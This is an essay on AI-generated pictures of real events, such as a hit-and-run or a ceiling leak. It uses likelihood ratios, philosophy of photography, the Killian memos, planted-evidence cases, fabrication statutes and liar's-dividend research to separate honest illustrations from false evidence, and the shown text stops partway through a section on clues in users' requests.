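# Fabricated illustrations of true events and when AI should help make them

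## What counts as a fabricated illustration of a true event

A fabricated illustration of a true event is a picture, video or sound clip of something that really happened but that no camera or microphone captured. Someone makes it afterwards from memory, testimony or documents. Painters, police artists and documentary makers have long made these illustrations. With AI image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, more people can now make them, and the results can look more like photographs. Even when the event is true, the result may be an honest illustration or false evidence.

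A driver says that a van hit her parked car and drove off. A garage has since repaired the car, and she has no photograph of it from before the repair. She asks an AI system for "a photo of the damage". Assume for now that her account is entirely true.

She could send the AI system the same message, word for word, for different purposes. She might attach the picture to an insurance claim where the insurer expects photographs. She might use it at a small-claims hearing to show the judge where her car stood and which way the van came, though a plain diagram would do for that, and courts treat an aid to explanation differently from proof. Or she might post it online to tell her friends what happened.

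*Admitting AI Art as Demonstrative Evidence*, a note in the *California Law Review*, describes a similar case, in which an injury lawyer whose client took no pictures at the scene of an accident might find a generated image useful. The note includes an image that Bing Image Creator made from the prompt "A red sedan that got T-boned on the left side by ..."

### Two claims in one picture

A person who shows others a picture of an event usually claims both that the event happened (the event claim) and that the picture captured it or its aftermath (the recording claim). An ordinary photograph supports both claims, so people rarely need to separate them. They do need to with the driver's picture, because a van did hit the car but the picture does not record the damage.

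The same split has turned up in war reporting. In *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, a report for the news agency AFP, Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026) examined a widely shared image of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand, and the file contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies images from Google's AI tools. But the encounter appears to have taken place. A video of the scene began circulating on 2 March, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and according to reports that day Kuwait had shot down three US warplanes by mistake. AFP also found an earlier, blurry version of the picture that verification tools classified as real. In *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*, the British fact-checkers Full Fact found strong evidence that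 AI had created or at least edited two pictures of damaged buildings under a moonlit sky, although they could not rule out that parts were genuine.

A video can also be accurately labeled as AI-generated but show an event that never happened. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of synthetic images as evidence, mentions a video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, China. The post was labeled as AI-generated, but no bridge had collapsed, and the authorities detained the person who published it.

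Knowing that AI made a picture therefore mostly settles the recording claim but leaves the event claim open. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test of how well current systems detect synthetic images, acknowledges that AI images can be true in content and that other images can be false. For simplicity, the benchmark still counts every synthetic image as untrustworthy visual evidence. That rule is reasonable for the recording claim, but it would be unfair to the driver to use it to decide whether the van hit her car.

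A photograph would add evidence that doesn't depend on the driver's word. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, takes this point from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who holds that what appears in a photograph depends on what was in front of the lens, whatever the photographer believes. If the van had hit the rear door, a photograph would show the dent there even if the driver remembered it on the front door. A generated picture follows her description, including any mistakes in it.

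Magnus thinks the contrast is less clean than that. A generator trained on photographs of Abraham Lincoln produces a face that depends indirectly on how Lincoln looked, and not on what the user believes about him. Magnus instead distinguishes photographs from generated pictures by their errors. Photographs lead people to confuse things that look alike, while generated pictures can also be wrong because of how the prompt is worded. When Magnus misspelled the name as "Ehbruham Lynkon", the portrait looked little like the president. The argument from training photographs might apply to a common model of van, but it doesn't apply to the dent, because nobody photographed it. The picture depends on the damage only through the driver's account. An adjuster who mistakes the picture for a photograph thinks there is evidence beyond the driver's word when there is none, which wrongs the adjuster even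 if the claim is true.

### Where invented detail comes from

Her account also contains far less detail than the picture will. The driver may say that the van dented the door without saying how deeply, because she does not remember or nobody asked. A photorealistic picture has to show a particular depth of dent, colour of paint and direction of light, so an image generator supplies whatever the words leave out. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) point out in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* that such models are designed to return an image even when the prompt contains unknown terms.

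*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) outlines how these systems work. One component converts the prompt into a sequence of numerical codes, and another uses those codes to guide the production of an image. In a diffusion model, one of the main designs, the second component starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. The finished picture doesn't show which features came from the prompt and which came from patterns in the training images.

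Some of this filling-in can be observed as it happens. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to read the internal state of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and answer questions about the picture it was going to produce. They tested it early, midway and late in the generator's 28 steps. Many of the questions concerned things the prompt had not mentioned, such as the colour of the letter for the prompt "capital letter a", which came out dark green. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved relatively little after step 6, while answers about textures, clothing and colours improved a good deal, probably because the general arrangement settles early and the surfaces later. The driver's request for "a photo of the damage" doesn't specify the street, the camera angle or the scraped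 paint. The generator would probably settle the street and camera angle first and the paint towards the end.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, a position paper by Kasaei and Rohban (2025), calls such additions hallucinations and sorts them into objects, attributes and relations. Invented detail is a broader term for anything visible or audible in a reconstruction that no witness, document or measurement supports. The red sedan prompt specifies the car's colour and body type, the side of the impact and the other vehicle. A generator might add broken glass or a bystander, which are objects. It might also give the car a buckled roof pillar, which is an attribute, or show the truck still pressed against the door, which is a relation. All of these look plausible, and all could be wrong about the client's accident. The buckled pillar would also suggest a harder impact and a more expensive repair.

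A longer prompt narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Abdoli and colleagues gave four commercial systems 48 detailed descriptions of real photographs, chosen for their difficulty, and a separate AI model graded the results. In each system's 48 pictures, the grader flagged unrequested elements as errors 9 times for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, 12 times for Ideogram 3.0 and 15 times for Hunyuan 3.0. For example, when given a description of four boys on the starting blocks of a swimming pool, Gemini 3 Pro Image put extra swimmers on the deck. These counts understate the amount of invention, because the grader penalised stray objects and similar faults but not plausible details that nobody had asked for, such as a shade of paint.

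Software can also add details before the image generator starts. According to OpenAI's documentation for its image tool, a chat model automatically revises the user's prompt. In the example there, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, though the original left unclear which animal wore it, and makes both animals cute and friendly. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar step that adds detail by default to prompts for the company's Imagen models. Google's service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, so a driver who writes a long and careful account may have less chance of finding out what the software added.

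Companies that sell these tools warn about this. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* includes a request for a realistic crowd scene in Bethel, New York, on 16 August 1969, during the Woodstock festival. The guide explains that the model can infer contextual details from the place and date, and advises users to check the clothing, staging and surroundings for accuracy. Users can follow that advice for Woodstock because many people photographed it. The driver can check her picture only against her memory, and she may have no memory of most of what it shows.

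People are a particular problem because the generator has to invent details that nobody saw. Suppose the driver asks for the van driver to be in the picture, though nobody got a good look at the person. The generator will supply a face with an apparent sex, age and skin colour. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models fill such gaps, using 1,831 scenes that evoke a known stereotype. When the prompt left the relevant attribute open, the model Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and its opposite in 5%. These figures are not a general rate, because the scenes were chosen from those in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, but newer systems from OpenAI and Google also scored towards the stereotyped end on the same scenes. Specifying the attribute can fail too. Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt was "a woman mover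 helping with relocation". In a hit-and-run case, the generator would be inventing a face for someone whom others may go looking for.

### Neighbouring kinds

Several kinds of made or altered media sit close together here, and people often call all of them "AI fakes".

A reconstruction is a picture, video, sound or model that someone makes after an event to show how it happened or may have happened. It doesn't have to involve AI. *Admitting AI Art as Demonstrative Evidence* recounts *People v. Duenas*, a California murder case in which a prosecution expert showed the jury a four-minute animation of her opinion about how the defendant fired seven shots and killed a police officer. The prosecution and the court both stressed repeatedly that the animation was only a demonstration. The driver's diagram for the small-claims hearing would be a simpler reconstruction.

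AI enhancement starts from a photograph, video or sound recording of the event itself. A model then adds plausible pixels or sounds that the recording did not contain. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, an enhanced frame from a genuine video went viral. Pretti was holding a phone, but Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick report that some people who saw the enhanced frame mistook the phone for a weapon. If the driver had one blurry night-time photograph of her car and asked an AI system to sharpen it, the edges of the dent might not be accurate either. If she instead uploaded a photograph of the repaired car and asked the system to put the dent back, the result would be a reconstruction. The photograph would be real, but it was taken after the repair, so the damage would be entirely made up.

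Invented speech attributes to a real person words they never said. Wu and colleagues cite a fraud against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram, in which the perpetrators used cloned voices of executives and fake message threads. Speech can also be partly invented. If a neighbour heard the van driver shout something before leaving, a generated clip might get the words right and still invent the voice and tone, which listeners largely rely on to judge anger or remorse.

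A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that someone presents as a genuine recording. The most familiar kind depicts an event that never happened. In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in northwest England, a suspected AI fake spread online that appeared to show major damage to a bridge in Lancaster. The earthquake had caused no reported damage, but Network Rail, which runs the country's rail infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half to inspect it, and 32 services were delayed (1News, 2025).

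By this definition, a deepfake can also show something true. If the driver sends her generated picture to the insurer as a photograph, it becomes a deepfake of a real collision, but the same file remains a reconstruction if she posts it for her friends and tells them that AI made it. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction between a scene image that serves as an illustration or hypothetical reconstruction and one that someone asserts to be a real event. The choice of tool does not determine the category either. According to Fortune (2026), Google expected people to use an image generator in Google Earth for purposes such as historical reconstructions, but users almost immediately produced fabricated disasters and false military installations, and the company dropped the feature a day after its rollout.

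### What the system can check

The discussion so far assumes that the driver is telling the truth, which the AI system usually cannot check. OpenAI's image tool, for example, works from a text prompt and, optionally, some images. AFP could confirm the scene in Kuwait because a video, satellite imagery and news reports existed independently of the suspect picture. A dented door on a side street leaves little such evidence. There may be a garage invoice or a neighbour who saw the van, but the system cannot question the neighbour, and an uploaded invoice could itself have come from an image generator.

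Some generators can now search the web while they work, which may help them show the street or a particular model of van accurately. Wu and colleagues note that accurate background details can make a false claim harder to spot. These details don't confirm that a van hit the car. Someone who had made up the collision could type the same request as the driver and get an equally convincing picture.

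## Why a true event does not make a made picture evidence

Suppose water came through a tenant's ceiling one night and ruined a bed. The plaster dried before anyone else saw it, and the landlord denies there was a leak. The tenant's phone was broken, so no photograph exists. An AI system could produce a convincing image in seconds, and the tenant wants to send it to the landlord, and later to a housing tribunal, as a photograph from that night.

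There is a good case for helping. The leak happened, so anyone the picture convinces will believe something true, and might otherwise have kept believing something false. Tenants with working phones can already convince people with a real photo. People often lack a recording for reasons unrelated to honesty. Victims of violence at home, mistreatment in a police cell or a hit-and-run on an empty street may have only their word, and listeners used to seeing video may hold that against them. On this view, the picture gives a truthful person the hearing they should have had anyway.

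This argument looks only at where the viewer ends up. It leaves out whether the viewer has any better reason to be there.

### How much a photograph adds

The likelihood ratio measures what a piece of evidence adds. It is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

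The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose the tribunal has heard the tenant's account and puts the probability of a leak at 0.6, which gives odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If the ceiling leaked, the chance that the tenant has a genuine photograph that appears to show it is 0.5. If it did not leak, the chance is 0.01, because a tenant might occasionally have a photograph of an older leak. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.01, or 50. Multiplying 1.5 by 50 gives odds of 75, which is a probability of 75/76, or about 0.987.

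Someone can generate a picture of a leaking ceiling just as easily whether or not the ceiling leaked. The picture's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the probability of a leak should stay at 0.6.

A viewer who mistakes the generated picture for a photograph will still assign the leak a probability of 0.987. That viewer is right about the leak but greatly overestimates the strength of the evidence. If 100 tenants with equally believable accounts all sent generated pictures, a tribunal that took them for photographs would expect about one false claim, when about 40 would be false.

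The 40 false claims matter even though this leak was real, because only the tenant knows that it was. The tribunal has to treat people with similar-looking evidence the same way.

The 0.6 already includes the tenant's account, so a viewer who becomes more confident after seeing a picture based on that account has counted it twice.

The same numbers show why people without photographs have a grievance. On these assumptions, the probability of having no photograph is 0.5 if the ceiling leaked and 0.99 if it did not. The ratio is about 0.51, so a tribunal that learns there is no photograph should lower its estimate of the probability that the ceiling leaked from 0.6 to about 0.43. For an honest tenant, this is bad luck. Explaining why there is no photograph would help, whereas a made picture would hide that there is none. If a repair receipt shows that the phone was already broken that night,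 the tenant could not have taken a photograph whether or not the ceiling leaked, and the probability goes back to 0.6.

Made pictures that pass as photographs also reduce the value of real ones. Suppose a fifth of the tenants without photographs, honest or not, begin sending generated pictures indistinguishable from genuine ones. The tribunal will then see an apparent photograph in 60% of true cases and about 21% of false ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 50 to about 2.9, and some of the tenants who caused that drop were telling the truth about their ceilings. A genuine photograph now raises the probability that a tenant's claim is true to only about 0.81.

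The philosopher Don Fallis makes a similar argument about video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes that have the colouring of venomous coral snakes. Harris explains in *Real Fakes* (2022) that the colouring is informative to the extent that venomous snakes are more likely to have it than harmless ones, so each mimic makes it less informative. Fallis predicted in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that once fakes were cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

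Other philosophers think the damage will be smaller. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, grants that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argues, from a richer model of animal signalling, that the threat could still be negligible. Harris thinks the damage depends on how likely convincing fakes are in a particular setting. A video of a politician using a slur is more suspect than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, although both are equally easy to fake. By that reasoning, holiday snapshots may keep most of their value as evidence. Pictures of damage, injuries and misconduct, which are the kind someone in the tenant's position wants, would lose more because people have more to gain by faking them.

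### Photographs as traces

The figure of 0.01 depends on the assumption that people rarely have photographs of things that did not happen. Philosophers disagree about what makes photographs reliable in this way. In *Transparent Pictures*, Walton (1984) gives the boldest answer, which is that we literally see things through photographs. On his view, someone who looks at an old photograph of a dead relative sees the relative, much as an astronomer sees a planet through a telescope, but someone who looks at a painting, however lifelike, does not see its subject in this way.

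Edwin Martin objected that footprints and seismograph traces are made as mechanically as photographs, yet nobody sees an earthquake through a seismograph trace. Walton replied in *Looking Again through Photographs* by restating a condition that separates photographs from handmade pictures, which is that the causal process must be suitably independent of human action. Whether looking at a photograph counts as seeing hardly matters for evidence. Nobody sees a burglar through a footprint, but it is good evidence that someone stood there because it is a trace of the event, unlike a picture made from the tenant's description.

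In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin reject transparency, the view that we see things through photographs. They argue that seeing something requires a process that carries information about where it is in relation to the viewer. A mirror does this, because its image changes when the object or the viewer moves. A photograph of a grandmother stays the same when its owner carries it across the room. They still think that photographs carry information about how things looked, as a working thermometer carries information about the temperature of a room. The reading is connected to the temperature by an objective probability that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A thermometer reading of 72°F carries no information about the room next door, even if that room happens to be at 72°F too. In much the same way, a made picture carries no information about a real leak, even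 if it happens to match it.

Cohen and Meskin also explain why viewers trust photographs more than paintings, even when a particular painting is accurate. Viewers sort pictures into familiar types, and they believe that photographs generally show how things looked but don't believe this of paintings. Drawings in bird guides are an exception, because readers recognise the type and rightly expect it to be accurate. This sorting helps to explain why viewers trust a photorealistic fake. They class it as a photograph, although it lacks the link to the event that makes photographs trustworthy. Cohen and Meskin add that the special standing of photographs depends on history and on what people believe about them, so it could have been different. If so, photographs could presumably lose that standing too.

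A genuine photograph also has the advantage of recording details by accident. Walton notes that photographs routinely include "stray chickens, facial warts, clutters of dirty dishes". Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* points out that a viewer may see something in a video that the person filming did not notice. An investigator could search a real photograph of the tenant's bedroom for things the tenant never mentioned, such as a tide mark on the skirting board or a clock showing the time. In a generated picture, these details would be invented. A clock showing the wrong time might make the investigator doubt a true account, and even one showing the right time would not confirm it.

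### Recordings as a check on testimony

Recordings also affect what people are willing to say. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that video and audio recordings act as a backstop for testimony, meaning knowledge that people pass on by telling each other things. This is partly because people can use recordings to correct false statements after the event. By 1974 President Nixon had denied for months that he knew about the Watergate cover-up, and aides had repeated the denials in public. Then a tape came out in which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

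Rini thinks that recordings do more good simply by being possible. People who know that a camera may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it carefully, even if they are not especially honest. She calls this passive regulation. After President Trump dismissed the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that there might be tapes of their conversations and later admitted that he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey's account, because he had given it when, for all he knew, a tape might contradict him.

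Rini uses a visit to a Berlin gallery to explain why a recording can be used to check testimony and a painting cannot. A nineteenth-century painting of a temple at Agrigento, in Sicily, looked wrong to her. She had been there but could not say what was wrong. A photograph showed that the painter had chosen a viewpoint that does not exist. The painting was a kind of testimony that depended on the painter's aims, and the photograph could be used to check it because it did not depend on those aims. The tenant's picture, like the painting, depends on the person whose account is in question, so it cannot be used to check that account.

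Her main fear is that people will stop trusting recordings altogether and then have less reason to be truthful. She also admits that the backstop mostly covers public events, since few people expect anyone to record what they say at home. This matters to the case for helping, because many of the people who are not believed for lack of a recording never had this protection. A made picture cannot give it to them, because its effect depends entirely on viewers' trust in real recordings.

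One objection is that people have manipulated photographs for well over a century without any such collapse. Rini replies that video is more gripping than a still picture, and that software can respond quickly to a challenge. Someone who doubts a recording might ask for another from a different angle, which used to be strong confirmation, but the tenant could now generate the second as easily as the first.

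Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky give a more optimistic answer in *Deepest Fakes* (2026). They imagine fakes that cost nothing and that no expert could distinguish from genuine recordings. They argue that courts would cope with these much as they coped with lying witnesses, paintings and doctored photographs, by having opposing sides test each item against the circumstances. They think jurors would become shrewder about media, and they expect that in the long run people would rely more on their own judgement and trust screens less reflexively.

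This is plausible for a trial with capable lawyers on both sides, but less so for a small tribunal where tenant and landlord represent themselves. Even if it is right, it barely helps the tenant. A tribunal that follows the advice will ask who took the picture, when and on what device, and will then rely on testimony from the plumber and the downstairs neighbour, and on the state of the mattress. The tenant could have offered all of this evidence without the picture, and would now also have to lie about the device.

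### "Fake but accurate"

The best-known defence of a false document about a true event concerns President George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. In September 2004, two months before a presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on that service, based partly on memos that seemed to come from the files of Bush's late commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian. Within hours, bloggers pointed out that the typeface and spacing looked like those of a modern word processor. Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, then told reporters that she had not typed the memos and believed they were fakes, but that they reflected what Killian had thought at the time. The *New York Times* headline was "Memos on Bush Are Fake but Accurate, Typist Says".

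CBS apologised for using the memos. In January 2005, an outside panel led by the former attorney general Dick Thornburgh and the former news agency chief Louis Boccardi found serious failures in how CBS had checked the memos and then defended them. The panel did not decide whether they were forgeries. CBS dismissed the producer and asked three executives to resign.

People who used the phrase as a defence were claiming that the event was true and setting aside whether the record was real. But the only support for "accurate" in the headline was Knox's memory, and Killian's widow and son disputed Knox's view of what he thought. That left one person's recollection against those of others, just as if nobody had ever produced the memos. On television the memos had seemed to be a written record from the time, independent of anyone's later memory or politics, but if they were fakes, they lacked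 that independence.

The *Daily Mirror*, a British newspaper, used the same defence that year for photographs. In May 2004 it published pictures that appeared to show soldiers of the Queen's Lancashire Regiment abusing an Iraqi prisoner. The army showed that the truck in the pictures had never been in Iraq, and the paper apologised for falling for a hoax. Its editor, Piers Morgan, who lost his job, had insisted that the pictures illustrated real misconduct by British troops. He was right that there had been misconduct. In September 2003 Baha Mousa, a hotel receptionist in Basra, had died in the regiment's custody with 93 injuries, and a public inquiry later found that soldiers had beaten him. The pictures added nothing to the evidence about his death, and for two weeks they gave the regiment's defenders a false accusation that they could fully rebut.

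### Planted evidence against a guilty suspect

Police officers who plant evidence sometimes justify doing so in a similar way, by saying that the suspect committed the crime and the court might otherwise let them go. Their argument is the same as the one for helping to make the picture, but with more at stake. By their reasoning, a guilty person goes to prison, the public is safer and the jury believes something true.

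In practice the officer may be wrong about the suspect. In December 1989 an intruder killed a family of four near Ithaca, New York, and set fire to their house. Police shot and killed the main suspect, Michael Kinge, while trying to arrest him. His mother, Shirley Kinge, had used a credit card stolen from the victims, so it was easy to think she had been involved. A jury convicted her of burglary and arson after a state police investigator, David Harding, testified that her fingerprints were on a petrol can from the house. Harding later admitted that he had faked the fingerprint evidence, and the burglary and arson convictions were overturned. Trials are meant to catch this kind of overconfidence, but they can't when the evidence is planted.

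Even if the suspect really is guilty, something would still be wrong with the verdict, and *The Gettier Problem and Legal Proof* (Pardo, 2010) helps to explain what. In a Gettier case, a person has a true belief and good grounds for it, but the belief is true only by luck. Most philosophers deny that such a person has knowledge. Pardo argues that the same gap between truth and justification can undermine a legal verdict.

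McBride (2017), in *Safety*, describes one of Pardo's examples. A woman sues the owner of the only taxi in town, and a video shows what appears to be his taxi hitting her. It is his taxi, but the town also contains hundreds of cars that look identical to it, which the jury does not know. The jury reaches the right verdict on apparently good evidence, but would have reached the same verdict if one of the other cars had hit her. Pardo calls such a verdict unsafe, meaning that in many similar situations the jury would have reached it on the same basis and been wrong. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, describes the same problem with deepfakes, where a person may form a true belief from a genuine video when a fake could easily have been in its place.

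McBride doubts that safety is quite the right test. In his counterexample, a gang plans to replace a guilty defendant with an innocent lookalike if a certain man gets onto the jury. The man fails the last of a hundred selection tests, so the gang never makes the switch, and the jury convicts the right person on an honest witness's testimony. The jury could easily have been wrong, yet it seems to know that the defendant is guilty. McBride suggests that the difference may be that the lookalike cars really exist, while the switch was only a possibility.

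Planted evidence is worse than either example. The video recorded the defendant's taxi, and the honest witness was describing the actual culprit. But a planted fingerprint has no connection with the crime. It would look the same if the suspect were innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of the tenant's picture.

A defender of the officer could answer that courts exist to get results, and that philosophers' standards for knowledge are too demanding for criminal justice. Someone who cares only about results would still have to count the innocent people convicted by officers who were sure, and the sound convictions that courts have to reopen once an officer's methods come out. Fabricating evidence is also objectionable apart from its results, because the jury is supposed to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The officer has already decided and tricks the jury into agreeing,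 while the defendant has no fair chance to challenge the officer's real reasons.

The tenant's position is more sympathetic. Nobody will go to prison over the ceiling, and the landlord probably has more money and better advice, so the harm and the blame are smaller. But the landlord still has to answer fabricated evidence, and the tribunal still loses the chance to decide how far to trust the tenant's word.

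### When fabricating evidence is an offence

Laws against fabricating evidence generally target the deception, whether or not the underlying claim is true. Many American states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, which covers fabrication in section 241.7. Under that section, a person who believes that an official proceeding or investigation is under way or about to start commits a misdemeanour by making, presenting or using "any record, document or thing knowing it to be false" to mislead a public servant involved in the matter, even if the person's case is otherwise sound.

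If the tenant tells the tribunal that the picture is a photograph from that night, it is a false record in the ordinary sense of the words, and its purpose is to mislead. The tenant's lawyer could argue that the picture is not false because the ceiling really leaked. But Diamantis and colleagues separate fake content from fake presentation, much like the split between the event claim and the recording claim. The picture's presentation is fake, and so is any content the generator invented. The section would not cover the same file if the tenant openly presented it as an illustration.

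The main federal statute in the United States, 18 U.S.C. 1519, is broader and much harsher. It covers anyone who knowingly "falsifies, or makes a false entry in any record, document, or tangible object" and intends to impede, obstruct or influence a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The word "influence" can cover someone with a true claim, because a person can intend to influence an investigation towards the correct result. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a case about a fisherman who got rid of undersized fish, the Supreme Court limited "tangible object" to objects used to record or preserve information. That limit excludes fish, but it does not protect someone who sends a federal disaster agency a made picture of real flood damage. A dispute with a private landlord would normally fall outside the statute, since no federal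 agency is involved.

In Canada, section 137 of the Criminal Code applies to a person who, with intent to mislead, "fabricates anything with intent that it shall be used as evidence" in a judicial proceeding, even one that has not begun. The maximum sentence is fourteen years. Again, the text includes no condition about whether the fact in dispute was true. English courts have considered good motives in a related setting, pressure on witnesses. In *R v Kellett*, reported in 1976, the Court of Appeal held that someone who pressures a witness by unlawful means, such as threats or bribes, can be guilty of perverting the course of justice even if the aim is to prevent perjury.

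The truth of the underlying claim can matter more in private law, though how much varies by country. In *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016), the owners of a cargo ship with a flooded engine room had lied to their insurers about how the crew responded to an alarm. The loss was real, and the policy covered it whether or not the lie was true. The UK Supreme Court decided by four to one that the insurers had to pay. The US Supreme Court had ruled for the insurers in *Claflin v. Commonwealth Insurance Co.* (1884), where a man whose goods had burned lied under oath about how he had paid for them. His policy had a clause against fraud, and he lost his cover even though he had apparently lied to protect his credit, not to cheat the insurers. A claimant who submits a made picture of real damage might therefore still be paid under one contract but lose the whole claim under another.

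### What happens when someone exposes the fake

If the tribunal finds out that the picture is fake, the probability that the tenant's claim is true will probably fall below 0.6, because that figure depended on the tenant's credibility. Suppose the tribunal thinks that people with false claims are four times as likely to submit fakes as people with true ones. That likelihood ratio of 0.25 lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.375, and the probability to about 0.27. Admitting that there was no photograph would have left the probability at 0.43, or at 0.6 with a good explanation. The number four is invented, like the others, but most tribunals would probably choose something above one.

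Exposing a fake may also hurt people who faked nothing. Wrongdoers can point to known fakes to dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. The main evidence for it comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then saw different responses the politician might have given, including a false claim that the story was misinformation. Schiff and colleagues expected such claims to work by making people unsure what was true and by rallying supporters against opponents.

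For scandals reported in text, a politician's false claim that the story was fake worked. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that it reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points in one comparison, to between 32% and 34%. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, reports that it worked better than apologising or saying nothing, and with voters of different parties. In another experiment, fact-checking could cancel the gain. The false claims did not reduce trust in the media.

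When participants saw the scandal on video, however, claiming it was fake made no significant difference, which is the opposite of what worries about deepfakes would suggest. But Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that a politician may succeed in discrediting genuine audiovisual evidence by calling it fake. The earlier result might reflect a time when fewer people had seen convincing fakes, but these two studies alone cannot establish that.

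All of these experiments concern politicians who lie about genuine reports. None tested what happens to a real victim after someone exposes a fabricated picture of what happened to them. The landlord would be in a stronger position than the politicians, because the accusation of fakery would be true. The landlord could then cast doubt on a neighbour's genuine recording of the dripping water, or on the next tenant's photographs. This would probably work at least as well as a false accusation, though nobody seems to have measured it.

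People also challenge recordings in court, and not always dishonestly. *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* (Favro) describes *United States v. Belt*, a murder case from a reservation in South Dakota. Footage from a relative's home security camera had gaps, one of them longer than 22 minutes, and a car ran over the victim during one of them. The defendants claimed that the relative had deleted parts to protect someone else. In 2026 a divided appeals court found this improbable and upheld the convictions. The majority accepted the footage because it matched other evidence, including eyewitness accounts of the vehicle, a fire on the victim's property and the arrival of the police. One judge dissented because the government had never established how the camera worked. When the court declined to rehear the case, another judge cited AI-generated video as a reason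 for trial courts to be stricter about what they admit.

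## Working out what the picture will be used for

An image generator can produce the same file for a tribunal, a novel or a joke between friends, so anyone handling a request has to start with how the picture will be used. That mostly means asking who will see it, what they will take it to be, what they will decide because of it, and who could suffer if it misleads them. The wording of the request often provides much of the answer, even when it can't show whether the event happened.

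### Audience, inference, decision and harm

Some viewers know the person who sends the picture and can ask about it, while others are strangers working through a queue of claims. The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that many businesses now act on pictures of things they haven't seen in person. Banks accept cheques from photographs, employers repay expenses from pictures of receipts, and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in photographs. Viewers in these jobs expect a picture to be a record of something real, so a request that mentions such a viewer leaves far fewer possible uses.

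The audience also includes people the user did not have in mind. In April 2026 a Facebook page about crime posted an AI-made image of body bags going into an ambulance in Hastings, New Zealand, as Gower (2026) reports in *Police, Netsafe warn about AI photo of body bags at triple-homicide scene*. A mother and her two small children had died there, but the scene in the image was invented. Anyone in the city could have come across it, including people who knew the family.

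Viewers judge what a picture is by its setting as well as its appearance. An insurance adjuster who opens a file called "damage photos" will assume that a realistic picture in it is a real photo, and probably won't be able to tell by looking if it isn't. In research by the actuarial firm Milliman, *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, even experienced professionals did no better than chance at spotting AI-manipulated photos of damage.

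The third question, about the decision, shows which details matter. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5844286*, a ruling on a British motorist's complaint, two engineers had compared photographs of the two cars in a collision. They noticed that neither car had the horizontal marks they would expect if both had been moving, and that one dent had a square shape in the middle that matched nothing on the other car. The insurer rejected the claim, and the ombudsman found that reasonable. Nobody settled whether the crash was staged or was real but exaggerated by the motorist, because either would have broken the policy's fraud term. AI played no part in the case, but the decision depended on scrape marks and the shape of a dent. An image generator would have to invent those details for the driver in the hit-and-run example.

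A fabricated picture can harm people outside the conversation. It may seem to accuse someone, or lead a viewer to pay money that nobody owes. It may also make it harder for people with genuine recordings to be believed. O’Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports that an insurance claims investigator has this concern. The picture can also harm the user, who may lose a valid claim.

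Whether a picture would deceive anyone depends on who will see it and what they will infer from it. The decision they might base on it and the harm that could follow determine how much doubt about deception is acceptable. If an AI system is unsure whether friends will realise that a picture of a ruined birthday cake is fabricated, it can reasonably go ahead. If it is equally unsure about a picture of a van with a readable number plate, it should wait until it knows more.

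### Clues in the request

Users often reveal the purpose without stating it. One clue is a request for the look of a phone camera, with harsh flash, slight blur and a crooked frame. These flaws make the picture resemble a recording without helping to explain how, for example, a door got dented. But there are innocent reasons to want them. Film-makers and game designers like this look, and an insurer might need such pictures to train its staff.

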